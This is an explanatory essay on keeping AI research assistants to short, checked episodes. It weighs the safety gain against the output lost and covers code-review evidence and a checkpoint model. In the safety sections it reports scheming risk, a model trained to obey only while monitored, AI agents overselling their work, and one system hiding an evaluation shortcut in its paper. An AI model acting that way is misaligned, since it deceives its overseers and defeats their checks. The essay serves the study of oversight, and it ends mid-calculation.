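# How far easier checking makes up for the output lost when AI research episodes are kept short

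## Why limit AI research to short episodes, and what the limit might give back

An AI research assistant is a program built around a large language model that can read papers, write and run code, carry out experiments and write up the results. AI companies give such assistants a growing share of their research, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The assistants can work for days without anyone stepping in. One proposal for keeping them safe is to confine them to short, bounded pieces of work. This clearly reduces output, but people may find short pieces easier to check, and a group that checks its work with less effort and misses fewer mistakes recovers some of the lost output. How much it recovers is an open question and probably depends a good deal on the kind of research.

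Under such a limit, a research group hands out work only in *episodes*, which are bounded pieces of AI work after which nothing carries over except what a person passes on. A researcher writes a brief with the question, the files the assistant may use and a cap on its time. The assistant does the work and returns a result, which then goes through a check. A check is any procedure, by a person or a machine, that ends in accepting or rejecting a piece of work. If the result passes, the researcher writes the next brief, including whatever the next episode needs, since the assistant will not remember the last one. A *long run* is AI work that continues for many hours or days without a person approving the steps in between. An overnight training job is not a long run, and even the strictest limit allows it, because no AI makes decisions while the job runs.

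### One experiment, done twice

Suppose a group wants to know whether a language model becomes more honest when the group adds training examples in which the model admits that it does not know an answer.

Run as one long episode, the experiment takes three days. On Monday a researcher gives the assistant the question and some computing power. The assistant picks tests of honesty, writes training examples, trains the model and gets poor scores. It then changes the examples and trains again, about thirty times. On Thursday it returns the best version with a ten-page report, in which it states that the change cut false statements by a third. The researcher has the report, the code and a log of several thousand actions.

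As a dozen episodes, with a check after each, the same experiment might go like this:

1. Propose a definition of honesty for the experiment and pick tests that fit it.
2. Score the unchanged model on those tests.
3. Write a first hundred training examples.
4. Write the full set, on the pattern of the hundred.
5. Search the full set for overlap with the test questions.
6. Write the training script.
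7. Train a small trial version and report what broke.
8. Train the full version.
9. Score it on the tests from the first episode.
10. Repeat the training and scoring with different random starting points.
11. Score the model on a fresh honesty test and on general ability.
12. Draft a conclusion from the accepted results.

If the training examples overlap with the test questions, the group now finds out before starting the full training. But it must either give up the thirty rounds of trial and revision or wait for a person at every round.

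Something close to the long version exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI researchers to work for up to 48 hours on one fault at a time, such as deception. Each AI researcher proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that in one run on deception, the AIs made more than 150 attempts and closed 82 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Each attempt was short and began in a fresh session, but the attempts were not separate episodes, because a memory file that the AI kept for itself carried over between sessions and a second AI, with no person involved, approved the code. If a person had approved just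 one step per attempt, they would have had to make a decision about every nineteen minutes, day and night, for two days. Across all ten faults the study produced 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues say is far more than a human could inspect by rerunning them.

### The safety motive

The limit is meant to reduce the risk of *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in order to gain power later for aims its developers did not intend. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its own situation, and produced by standard training on varied long tasks. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that such a model would be performing well in substantial part to seek power, and he named shorter training tasks as a fairly simple way to lower the risk. He argued that a model trained on month-long tasks will be more used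 to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, both of which a schemer needs. He also thought it risky to use short training to instil long-term aims, because people who reward behaviour for its likely effects years ahead cannot easily tell which long-term aim they are encouraging.

This argument does not fully fit the proposal, because Carlsmith defines an episode by how the model is trained. It is the span of time after an action within which training directly penalises the model for ignoring the consequences. A group that gives one-hour briefs to a model trained on month-long tasks has shortened the work but not the training episodes. The limit then restricts what a scheming model could do between checks, which is useful, but it does not make the model less likely to be a schemer. Even training on short episodes does not rule out long-term goals. In Carlsmith's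 example, a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes could still learn to want gold coins for all time.

Recent evidence bears on only part of the chain. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave an open model the long-term goal of maximising help to all users over time, the view that rules are only a means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then trained it to obey business rules that got in the way of helping people. Before this training, the model obeyed 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the difference was 43 to 95 points. A control model without the implanted traits showed no such difference in two of the three tasks. So a model with a long-term goal and these other traits can learn to obey only while monitored, even when the reward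 does not favour that behaviour. But the researchers implanted the goal themselves and did not vary the length of the tasks. Whether longer tasks produce such goals is still a matter of argument.

Carlsmith thought that models with short-term goals could do much of alignment research, such as writing papers under supervision over fairly short spans, running brief experiments, finding bugs in code, and attacking a system to expose its weak points. His case rests on the difference between recognising good work and producing it. For example, you might want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but have no idea how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for next steps as events unfold. The AI's only goal is the reward you give for each immediate suggestion, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If you can tell a good next step from a bad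 one, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. A system with only short-term goals can therefore help you reach a long-term goal that is beyond your own abilities.

Carlsmith notes in a footnote that if bad plans can persuade the supervisor, the result is plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for a takeover. This is reassuring for safety, but for a research group it means that the characteristic failure of short-horizon work is the *undetected error*, a mistake in work that passed its check and that the group accepted.

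He also lists reasons to stay pessimistic. The tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard for people even to supervise, let alone do. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one, a worry he shares. And the approach may lose out to competitors who train AIs on long-term goals, which he expects people may well do anyway. Easier checking would help with the last of these, because a careful group would lose less output, but it wouldn't help with work that nobody can check.

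### Supervising the steps

In April 2022 Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant, made an earlier form of the checking argument when it argued for supervising process rather than outcomes. In Ought's terms, developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole against final results. A process-based system breaks a task into parts that people understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on the basis of process, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it but had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

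Ought had two reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes. First, for long projects such as alignment research, data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect. Second, once a system is clever enough, optimising it against a measured outcome will favour gaming the measure wherever that is easier than doing the task. On this view, the fundamental problem is to break long tasks into short ones that each make sense independently. Any group that keeps episodes short faces the same problem. A task like "Write the training script" makes sense by itself, but "Decide what to try next, given thirty failed versions" needs a brief so full that writing it is most of the work.

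Ought conceded that training a system end to end almost always does better on any single measure, and that such systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Some later tests favoured supervising the process. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that feedback on each step of a solution worked better than feedback on the final result, even when judged by final results. Mathematics suits this method because a reader can usually tell whether a step is right. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement much like the one in the billion-dollar story. It optimised a model only for near-term reward, which the overseer set by judging how useful each action would be later on. The method prevented forms of multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced, even where the overseer could not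 detect them. The tests used two-step tasks for language models and somewhat longer ones in simple grid worlds, which are far removed from three days of research.

People can judge some research steps more reliably than others. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria on which experts agree. *Fuzzy tasks* lack clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result, as they do over what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, while on others human judgement goes wrong systematically. In the honesty experiment, whether the script runs is crisp, but whether the chosen tests measure honesty is fuzzy, and so is whether a better score means anything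 about how the model will behave outside them. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that tasks which look crisp contain many small judgement calls, such as what to look for or how to present a result. Cutting the experiment into twelve pieces makes none of these judgements easier in itself, but it lets a person review the definition of honesty on the first morning, when it can still be changed with little rework.

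### Counting what survives

*Apparent productivity* is the amount the assistants produce. *Net output* is the number of correct accepted results per hour of human work, less the harm done by accepted wrong ones. The two measures can rank short and long work differently. Suppose long runs give a group ten findings a month, four of them wrong, and short episodes give it seven, one of them wrong. The group spends the same human hours either way and accepts every finding. Apparent productivity is higher for the long runs, but both ways of working yield six correct findings, and the long runs leave colleagues four false ones to build on instead of one. If the long runs produced twice as much at the same error rate, they would yield twelve correct findings to the short episodes' six, but the harm from their eight false ones would count against that lead.

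Apparent productivity may overstate real output more for long work than for short work. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger or harder tasks and on those a program cannot easily check. This is a practitioner's impression, given without an error rate.

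Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports one case in which nine copies of the model Claude spent five days, 800 hours of work in total, on ways of training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between the two models, where two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in a week. When staff tried the best method in the company's production training, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, and nothing in the trial suggests that shorter episodes would have produced a method that held up better. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the AIs made much less progress, because they could no longer start with small experiments and adapt their plans to the results. Stopping for approval is different from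 following a fixed sequence, but dividing up research in advance risks a similar loss.

Short episodes could raise net output in four ways. Checking may take less effort in total, fewer errors may go undetected, other people may find the results easier to reproduce, and the group may find it easier to trace an error to the step that introduced it. But *joining*, which means combining the outputs of separate episodes into one result or conclusion, takes effort, and any research that cannot be done in short pieces is lost. That loss matters more as AIs take on tasks lasting weeks.

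## What a human check costs, and what it misses, as the work gets longer

Easier checking can make up for lost output only if a dozen small checks take a person less time than one large one, or let fewer mistakes through. Both depend on what a person does during a check. The best-studied case is code review, in which one programmer reads another's proposed change before it joins the project. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves (2025) observed and interviewed ten experienced reviewers as they worked through 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers typically built up context first, then inspected the code by reading it, testing it and managing the discussion around it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds that reviewers orient themselves before they read any of the changed code and have to make decisions throughout the review.

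A check on a piece of AI research would go much the same way. In the fifth episode of the honesty experiment, for example, the assistant searches the training examples for overlap with the test questions. The reviewer first works out which tests the group picked, where the examples came from, and what would count as overlap, then reads the report and the search code. Something will probably look doubtful, perhaps whether the search catches more than exact matches. To test that, the reviewer plants a reworded test question among the examples and runs the search again. The reviewer then accepts the result or sends it back.

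### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Part of a check takes about as long for a short piece of work as for a long one. Recalling the question, finding the files and working out what the piece is for might take twenty minutes for a one-page result and not much more for a ten-page one. A group spends this fixed time again on every episode. Reading time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the piece. Testing time can grow faster, because the reviewer has to check whether the parts fit together as well as whether each one is right. Three parts can have up to three links between them, six parts up to fifteen, and twelve parts up to sixty-six.

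A simple formula keeps these costs apart:

checking time = F + r × n + s × L

Here F is the fixed time every check takes regardless of length, n is the number of parts, and r is the time to read one part. L is the number of links between parts that need checking, and s is the time to check one link. If every part may depend on every other, L equals n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n.

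Suppose each review takes a fixed 20 minutes, plus 10 minutes to read each part and 2 minutes to check each link between two parts. If every part links to every other, reviewing twelve parts as one piece takes 20 + 120 + 132 = 272 minutes. If the group cuts the work into four pieces of three parts each, the fixed time rises to 80 minutes, the reading stays at 120, and the links inside the pieces take only 24. The total is 224 minutes, 48 fewer than before, but it leaves out the 54 links between pieces. If someone still has to check those, they take another 108 minutes, and the total rises to 332, an hour more than the uncut work needed.

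Cutting the work into pieces saves time only where a checker can rely on an accepted piece without going back through the work behind it. If later work uses just the accepted result of each earlier piece, six links between pieces replace the 54 links between parts, and the total comes to 236 minutes. The minutes are invented, but whatever the real figures, cutting saves time only if it removes more link checking than the fixed checking time it adds. In the honesty experiment, someone checking the training script needs to know little beyond the format of the examples. But checking the final conclusion requires knowing the definition of honesty, the choice of tests, the search for overlap and the spread of results across random starting points, so cutting the work into twelve pieces saves very little time there.

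The fixed time a check takes also depends on the project around the piece of work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 comments that reviewers left on AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in 2,034 code repositories. In 6.5 percent of the comments, the reviewer named an existing function, file or other item that the change did not touch. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many references. The odds of such a reference rose by a factor of 1.35 with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, apparently most steeply between small and mid-sized repositories, and pull requests by people showed a similar rise. The rise was about as steep in repositories that had a file of written guidance for the AI, although that estimate is imprecise. Farrag did not measure review time, but the pattern suggests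 that the context a reviewer needs can grow with the project even when the piece of work stays short.

### Whether checking outgrows producing

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe a *verification asymmetry*, in which the tasks most worth delegating to an AI are also the hardest to verify. They argue that reviewing a 200-line script someone else wrote takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the logic that the author worked out along the way. Once an AI has a plan, the work it must do to produce a piece grows roughly with the length of the piece. The human effort of checking grows with length and also with depth of inference, meaning how far conclusions rest on earlier conclusions, since a checker who skips a level can miss an error that compounds. On this argument, the gap between the effort of generating and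 that of verifying widens as tasks become more complex.

This seems to conflict with Carlsmith's case for short-horizon assistants, which assumes that people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. Both may be right about different kinds of work. Someone who could never have invented a training method can still score the trained model on new questions, without following the reasoning behind the method. But to check the claim that the chosen tests measure honesty, a reviewer has to think the matter through, much as the author should have done.

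Feng and Liu offer no measurements, and some of their examples don't fully support their conclusions. They rightly point out that auditing an experiment for subtle bugs requires the same expertise as building it, but the audit doesn't necessarily take as many hours. Their argument is most convincing for long chains of reasoning whose end result nobody can test independently.

A checker also has trouble knowing when to stop. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), observes that people generally know when something they are making is done. A person checking AI output does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. Longer output gives the checker more places to look, which makes it harder to judge when it is reasonable to stop.

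The length of an output can be a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. They say a check takes longer when the material is new, evidence is scarce, the researcher knows the field less well, or more depends on the answer. An expert may need only minutes to settle a claim that would take a novice days. In the honesty experiment, the whole output of the first episode might be half a page that defines honesty and names two tests, yet it may well be the hardest of the twelve to check. The eighth episode, which trains the full model, may return thousands of lines of log that a reviewer can skim for crashes.

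Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term *verification debt* for checking that still needs to be done on material the group already relies on. The debt begins when an unchecked idea shapes an experiment or supports another claim; an idea that everyone still treats as speculative creates none. Each step that depends on the idea makes a mistake more damaging and the original reasons for the idea harder to reconstruct. They propose "decision gates" at which an accountable person either clears the debt or explicitly accepts it. How far apart to place the gates requires a separate calculation.

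Their article is a commentary and contains no data, but it points to a weakness in limiting episodes by time. A one-hour cap limits how much the assistant can do before someone looks, but not how long the result takes to check. A group that approves the half-page definition on Monday without much thought will rely on it for eleven more episodes, every one of which may pass its own check.

### A model in which effort stays proportional to size

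Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model of human effort around novelty and the number of decisions in a task. The task consists of E separate decisions, and a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, in the sense that the AI cannot reliably predict what the human wants. Human effort, H, has four parts: specifying what is wanted in the novel decisions, verifying the output, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces that the AI can handle. Liang assumes that each part is proportional to the size of the task:

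H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three constants are the effort per decision for verification, correction and decomposition. A better AI lowers their sum, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort.

Liang then adds verifiability, v, which runs from 0 when only a person can judge the output to 1 when a program can do it. For a numerical illustration the formula is:

H / E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

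In this model, human effort is the sum of the effort spent on novel decisions, verification, and basic coordination, where one unit is the effort needed to specify one novel decision. When automatic checks are available, the AI corrects itself at a rate of 0.8, which reduces the effort spent on novel decisions by 80 percent. For a task of 1,000 decisions, 30 percent of them novel, the total is 300 + 50 + 20 = 370 units with no automatic checking and 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 units with full automatic checking. For a task ten times as large, the totals are 3,700 and 800. Better verifiability reduces the human effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

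Most of the saving in this example, 240 units, comes from the formula reducing the cost of novelty when the AI can correct itself. Removing human verification saves only 50 of the original 370 units. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang says that verifiability does not change the cost of novelty, because knowing whether an output is correct does not tell you what the correct output is. If that is right, the fully checkable task still takes 320 units, and the benefit is small.

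The proportional growth is an assumption, as Liang acknowledges in calling the result "essentially bookkeeping". The model assigns each decision a fixed amount of human effort and treats the decisions as roughly independent. Liang's simulations rest on the same assumptions, so they illustrate the result without testing it. In the simulations with 30 percent of decisions novel, a more capable AI that corrects itself cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, almost entirely because people have fewer errors to correct. The effort of specifying the novel decisions stays at 0.30.

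If human effort is proportional to the size of the work, short episodes save no checking. Twelve pieces of 100 decisions each take the same effort as one piece of 1,200, plus the fixed effort of eleven more checks. Short episodes save effort only if the decisions depend on one another so that effort grows faster than size. Liang discusses the opposite case, in which one high-level decision settles many smaller ones and specification takes less effort. Liang also allows that tests and proof checkers could make verification take almost the same effort at any size. Feng and Liu's deep chains of inference would favour short episodes. Measurements are needed to decide between Liang's case and theirs.

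### Reviewing time in practice

The largest studies measure elapsed time. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, found no relationship between the size of 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects and the time each took to merge into the main body of code. Another 401,790 reviews on two other platforms gave the same result. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports a trial of an AI review assistant in which the correlations between lines changed and review time were 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 in the three groups, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

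These results cast doubt on the idea that small pieces pass through a group faster. They are much weaker evidence about reviewers' effort, because time to merge includes the wait for a reviewer. A change may wait three days for a review that takes ten minutes. The review times in the *DeputyDev* trial may also include waiting.

Counts of comments and reviews are a closer measure of the effort a check takes. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), these counts follow the size of a change more closely than time to merge does, which suggests that effort and delay are different. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also links effort to the amount and spread of change that reviewers must inspect, but it describes the same exceptions as Celik and Al-Hashimi. A small change may need a long discussion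 if it raises a design question, and a large one may go through quickly if it follows an established pattern.

Comment counts are also an imperfect measure of reviewers' effort. Automated tools comment on pull requests too, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that this can inflate the apparent effort. Difficult changes also attract more comments whatever their size, so a raw count cannot separate the effect of size from that of difficulty. Acceptance rates have the same problem. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) finds that reviewers merge larger AI-written changes less often, even after allowing for which AI wrote them and how engaged the reviewers were, but this may be because large changes tire reviewers or because they are worse. The records therefore support a link between the size of a change and the effort of reviewing it, but they cannot show whether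 effort grows in proportion to size or faster.

### Errors that leave no trace in the report

A checker can read every word of a report and still miss an error, if the report contains no sign of it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much this matters for research that AI systems carry out from start to finish. They looked for four faults:

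- choosing benchmarks (standard tests) that are easy or unrepresentative;
- data leakage, where test material gets into the training data;
- misuse of metrics, such as reporting only the flattering one;
- post-hoc selection, which means trying many versions on the test data and reporting the one that scores best.

For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. If the AI systems rarely or never committed a fault on their own, the researchers inserted it by hand. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. An auditor then judged the projects under two conditions. In one, it had only the final paper, the task description and a set of rules for spotting the fault. In the other, it also had the code and the run logs.

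With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It flagged 47 percent of the faulty projects and 44.3 percent of the sound ones, so its verdict carried almost no information. With the code and logs, accuracy rose to 74 percent, and the auditor caught 78.3 percent of the faulty projects while wrongly flagging 30 percent of the sound ones. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5 to 80 percent, which makes sense because the code that splits the data can reveal the fault directly. The auditor caught 67 percent of the projects with post-hoc selection, up from 32 percent. That fault is a particular risk in the long version of the honesty experiment, where the assistant tries about thirty sets of examples and the report describes the best one.

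Not all the faults in the study were planted. In one run, an AI system evaluated its method on only part of the data it was given, scored slightly above the best result that should have been possible, and did not mention the shortcut in its paper.

The auditor in this experiment was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a human expert might learn more from a paper, or less from a log. Luo and colleagues also did not vary the length of the work. They studied missing evidence, and their remedy is to give the checker more to read. The extra reading is easy for a language model, but a researcher who receives a ten-page report would also have to go through several thousand logged actions and, at the auditor's rate, would still miss more than a fifth of faulty projects. Short episodes would give a person the same evidence in smaller amounts, and earlier, before other work depended on it.

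A human check depends on the evidence being available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A group that runs its own assistants can keep full records, but outside reviewers often have to work without them.

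### Size, fatigue and trust

Reviewers find fewer errors in larger pieces of work, even when they can see everything relevant. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI reviewers to examine 1,000 pull requests from 98 open repositories. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later identified. The study estimated the effect of size while holding other factors constant, including the bug's severity, the type of change, and whether the bug was visible in the changed lines.

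The odds of catching the bug were 0.591 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale), so a 70 percent chance of catching it would fall to about 58 percent. Visibility made a bigger difference. The odds were 2.6 times as high for a bug that showed in the changed lines as for one that required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a trial run, so a 70 percent chance with a visible bug would become about 47 percent with a hidden one.

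This is the strongest large-scale evidence that size matters apart from difficulty, but it is correlational, and a language model rated visibility and severity. The size estimate also comes from AI reviewers, which miss somewhat different things than people do. The people in these records were better at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. The best AI reviewer found 71.9 percent of the bugs in its first five comments, and adding the original human reviewers' findings raised the figure to 82.1 percent.

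Studies that do not adjust for difficulty are harder to interpret. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. The odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7 percent with each additional file in the pull request, which compounds to about 60 percent over ten additional files. A file without comments may still have had a careful reader, so they also counted how often files changed again in the next pull request were changed to fix a bug. The figure was above 60 percent for pull requests of two or three files, 35 percent for those of ten, and above 59 percent for those of more than twenty.

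Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones spread their attention too thin. If so, very short episodes could let more errors through. But this inference deserves little weight, because the overall association was weak and small changes may be more common in code that already has problems. In that case, later bug fixes there would have little to do with the size of the change.

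An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, provides better evidence on attention. The 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last, and they spent less time on the later files. The experiment was controlled, so differences in the files' difficulty are unlikely to explain the result. In an earlier survey by Rahman's group, 57.6 percent of 1,355 developers said that the usual alphabetical order of files makes them switch context more often and adds to fatigue. Short episodes would put each part of the work nearer the start of a check. Whether that helps depends on whether the reviewer starts each check fresh, and someone who has to do twelve in an afternoon may not.

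Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. These findings do not show whether trust depends on the length of the work. People may be more willing to read one page properly than fifty, and Feng and Liu expect tired researchers to skim. But it is about as plausible that a reviewer who has accepted eleven good episodes in a row will hardly look at the twelfth.

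Giving the reader an AI reviewer's comments does not reliably solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. Over-trust also affects AI reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' own trials, some AI reviewers missed the bug because they accepted misleading descriptions of a change or comments in the code.

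### Length, or what comes with it

One way to separate length from difficulty is to give one group of reviewers a piece of work whole and another group the same work in pieces. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) did this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. Half received a single pull request that combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and the other half received the two changes as separate pull requests. Reviewers of the separate changes raised fewer false alarms and did more to seek out context. But they found no more defects, understood the purpose of the changes no better, and took about as long.

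This was one small experiment. With fourteen people per group, it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. The program was a simple game of about 3,000 lines, and cutting a change in two is mild compared with cutting it into twelve. Di Biase and colleagues also mention earlier work with more encouraging results. Tao and Kim (2015) found that students completed review tasks better, in similar time, when unrelated changes came separately. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) found reviewers more effective on small changes than on long and complex ones, though that comparison doesn't separate the effects of length and complexity. Still, if length alone were the main reason reviewers miss defects, cutting the same material in two should have made some visible difference in Di Biase and colleagues' experiment.

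Length itself most likely has a real but fairly modest effect on checking, through the reviewer's attention. The order effect in Fregnan's experiment and the adjusted figures from the AI reviewers both suggest this. Much of the remaining effort, and many of the missed problems, probably come from things that tend to accompany length. Longer work usually contains more novel decisions and more links between parts, and its final report leaves out more of what happened along the way.

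Short episodes help most with missing steps, because a person sees each intermediate product while it is still easy to inspect. They reduce the work of checking links only where later work can rely on an accepted result without reopening it. They don't make novel judgements, such as how to define honesty, any easier. A group deciding where to end an episode should therefore give more weight to how much a reviewer would need to know to judge the result than to how many hours the assistant has worked.

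## How often to stop and check

The more often a group stops its AI to check its work, the more time it spends on checks, but the less work it throws away when a check finds an error. The total time lost to checks and discarded work is lowest at an episode length somewhere between the extremes. Under some simplifying assumptions, a group can calculate that length from the AI's error rate and how long a check takes.

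### The checkpoint law

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, do this for a task of n steps, each of which builds on the one before. They assume that the AI gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and that one wrong step spoils everything after it. The work is checked after every k steps. Each check takes as much work as c steps and never makes a mistake. If a check finds a fault, the AI returns to the last *checkpoint*, the point where the work last passed a check, and redoes all k steps. For a group that works in episodes, k is the length of an episode.

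An episode passes only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − ε)^k. On average, then, the AI needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts, just as someone tossing a fair coin needs two tosses on average to get heads. Each attempt costs k steps of work plus c for the check, and the task contains n/k episodes. The expected cost of the whole task, measured in steps, is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

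Take a task of 16 steps, an error rate of 4.9 percent per step, and a check that costs as much as four steps:

| Steps per episode (k) | Cost if nothing fails | Average attempts per episode | Expected cost T(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.05 | 84 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.11 | 53 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.22 | 39 |
| 8 | 24 | 1.49 | 36 |
| 16 | 20 | 2.23 | 45 |

Shortening episodes reduces the total effort only down to a certain length. With one check at the end, more than half of all attempts fail, and each failure means redoing the whole task. Splitting the work into two episodes of eight steps reduces the total effort from 45 to 36. Splitting it into four raises the effort slightly, and checking after every step takes more than twice as much effort as using four episodes, because the group then has to run at least sixteen checks.

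To find that point exactly, divide the cost by n, which gives (1 + c/k) × (1 − ε)^(−k) per step. Longer episodes shrink the first factor and swell the second. The derivative is zero at

k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

When errors are rare, β is almost the same as ε. In the example k* is 7.1, and among the lengths that divide 16 evenly, 8 is the cheapest. If ε and c × ε are both small, a simpler formula is close enough:

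k* ≈ √(c/ε)

The square root arises because checking adds about c/k to the work per step and redoing adds about ε × k, and their sum is smallest where the two are equal. In the example, the approximation gives 9.0 steps, which is slightly too long.

Because of the square root, an AI that errs a hundredth as often should go only about ten times as long between checks. Even so, a fixed cap on episode length adds more to the group's cost as AIs improve. At the error rate in the example, a cap of eight steps adds nothing. At a hundredth of that rate, the best length is about 88 steps, and the same cap raises the cost by about 38 percent.

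The law also gives the AI's time and the reviewer's time equal weight, whereas net output depends on human hours. If only the reviewer's time counted, the best episode length would be 1/β, or about 20 steps at the example's error rate, so a reviewer would check a 16-step task once, at the end. The more valuable a reviewer's time is compared with the AI's, the longer the episodes should be.

### The older rule for computers

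Zhao and colleagues trace the square root to a rule for long computations on large machines, where engineers save a program's state at intervals so that it doesn't have to start over after a crash. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974, and J. Daly later refined it to allow for recovery time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives Young's interval as roughly √(2Cμ), where C is the time needed to save the state and μ is the average time between errors.

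The formula contains a 2 because a crash stops the program at once, on average halfway through an interval, and wastes half an interval of work. A mistake in research usually goes unnoticed until the check, so the AI carries on to the end of the episode and the group loses the whole episode's work. This doubles the work lost to each error and removes the 2 from the formula.

Some errors go unnoticed until long after the next check. Aupy and colleagues show that this delay increases the time lost to each error but leaves the best interval unchanged, provided that someone can identify the last sound checkpoint and still has a copy. A research group would likewise need to keep its earlier accepted versions, since a fault noticed in the ninth episode may date from the third.

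### Checks that take longer on longer work

So far we have assumed that a check takes the same time however much work it covers, but a person needs longer to read more. Suppose instead that a check has no fixed time, and that each step takes r times as long to check as to do. The time per step is then (1 + r) × (1 − ε)^(−k). This grows with the episode length k, so the best length is a single step, because longer episodes save no checking time and put more work at risk.

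Each human check also involves a fixed amount of work, F. Zhao and colleagues show that if the total work of a check is F + r × k, the original law still holds with F/(1 + r) replacing c. If the fixed part takes as much work as four steps, and reading a step takes as much work as doing it, the best length in the example falls from 7.1 to 5.4. If a reviewer also has to check the links between parts, the work grows faster than in proportion to k, and the best length is shorter still.

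So the case for longer episodes depends on how much work each check takes regardless of the episode's length. A group that wants to keep episodes short without losing much output would benefit from reducing that work, perhaps by having every episode return its results in the same layout.

### Checks that miss errors

Real checks let some mistakes through and reject some good work. Suppose that every step gets its own check and the AI retries until one of its attempts passes. Write m for the share of wrong attempts that the check misses and w for the share of right ones that it wrongly rejects. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is then

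q = εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − w))

Suppose the AI gets 5 percent of steps wrong, and the check misses 30 percent of the mistakes and never rejects good work. Out of 1,000 attempts, 950 are right and pass. Of the 50 wrong ones, 15 also pass, so the share of accepted steps that are wrong, q, is 15 out of 965, or about 1.6 percent. A chain of 16 steps fails if any one of them is wrong, so its chance of failing is 1 − (1 − q)^16, or 22 percent, compared with 56 percent with no checks.

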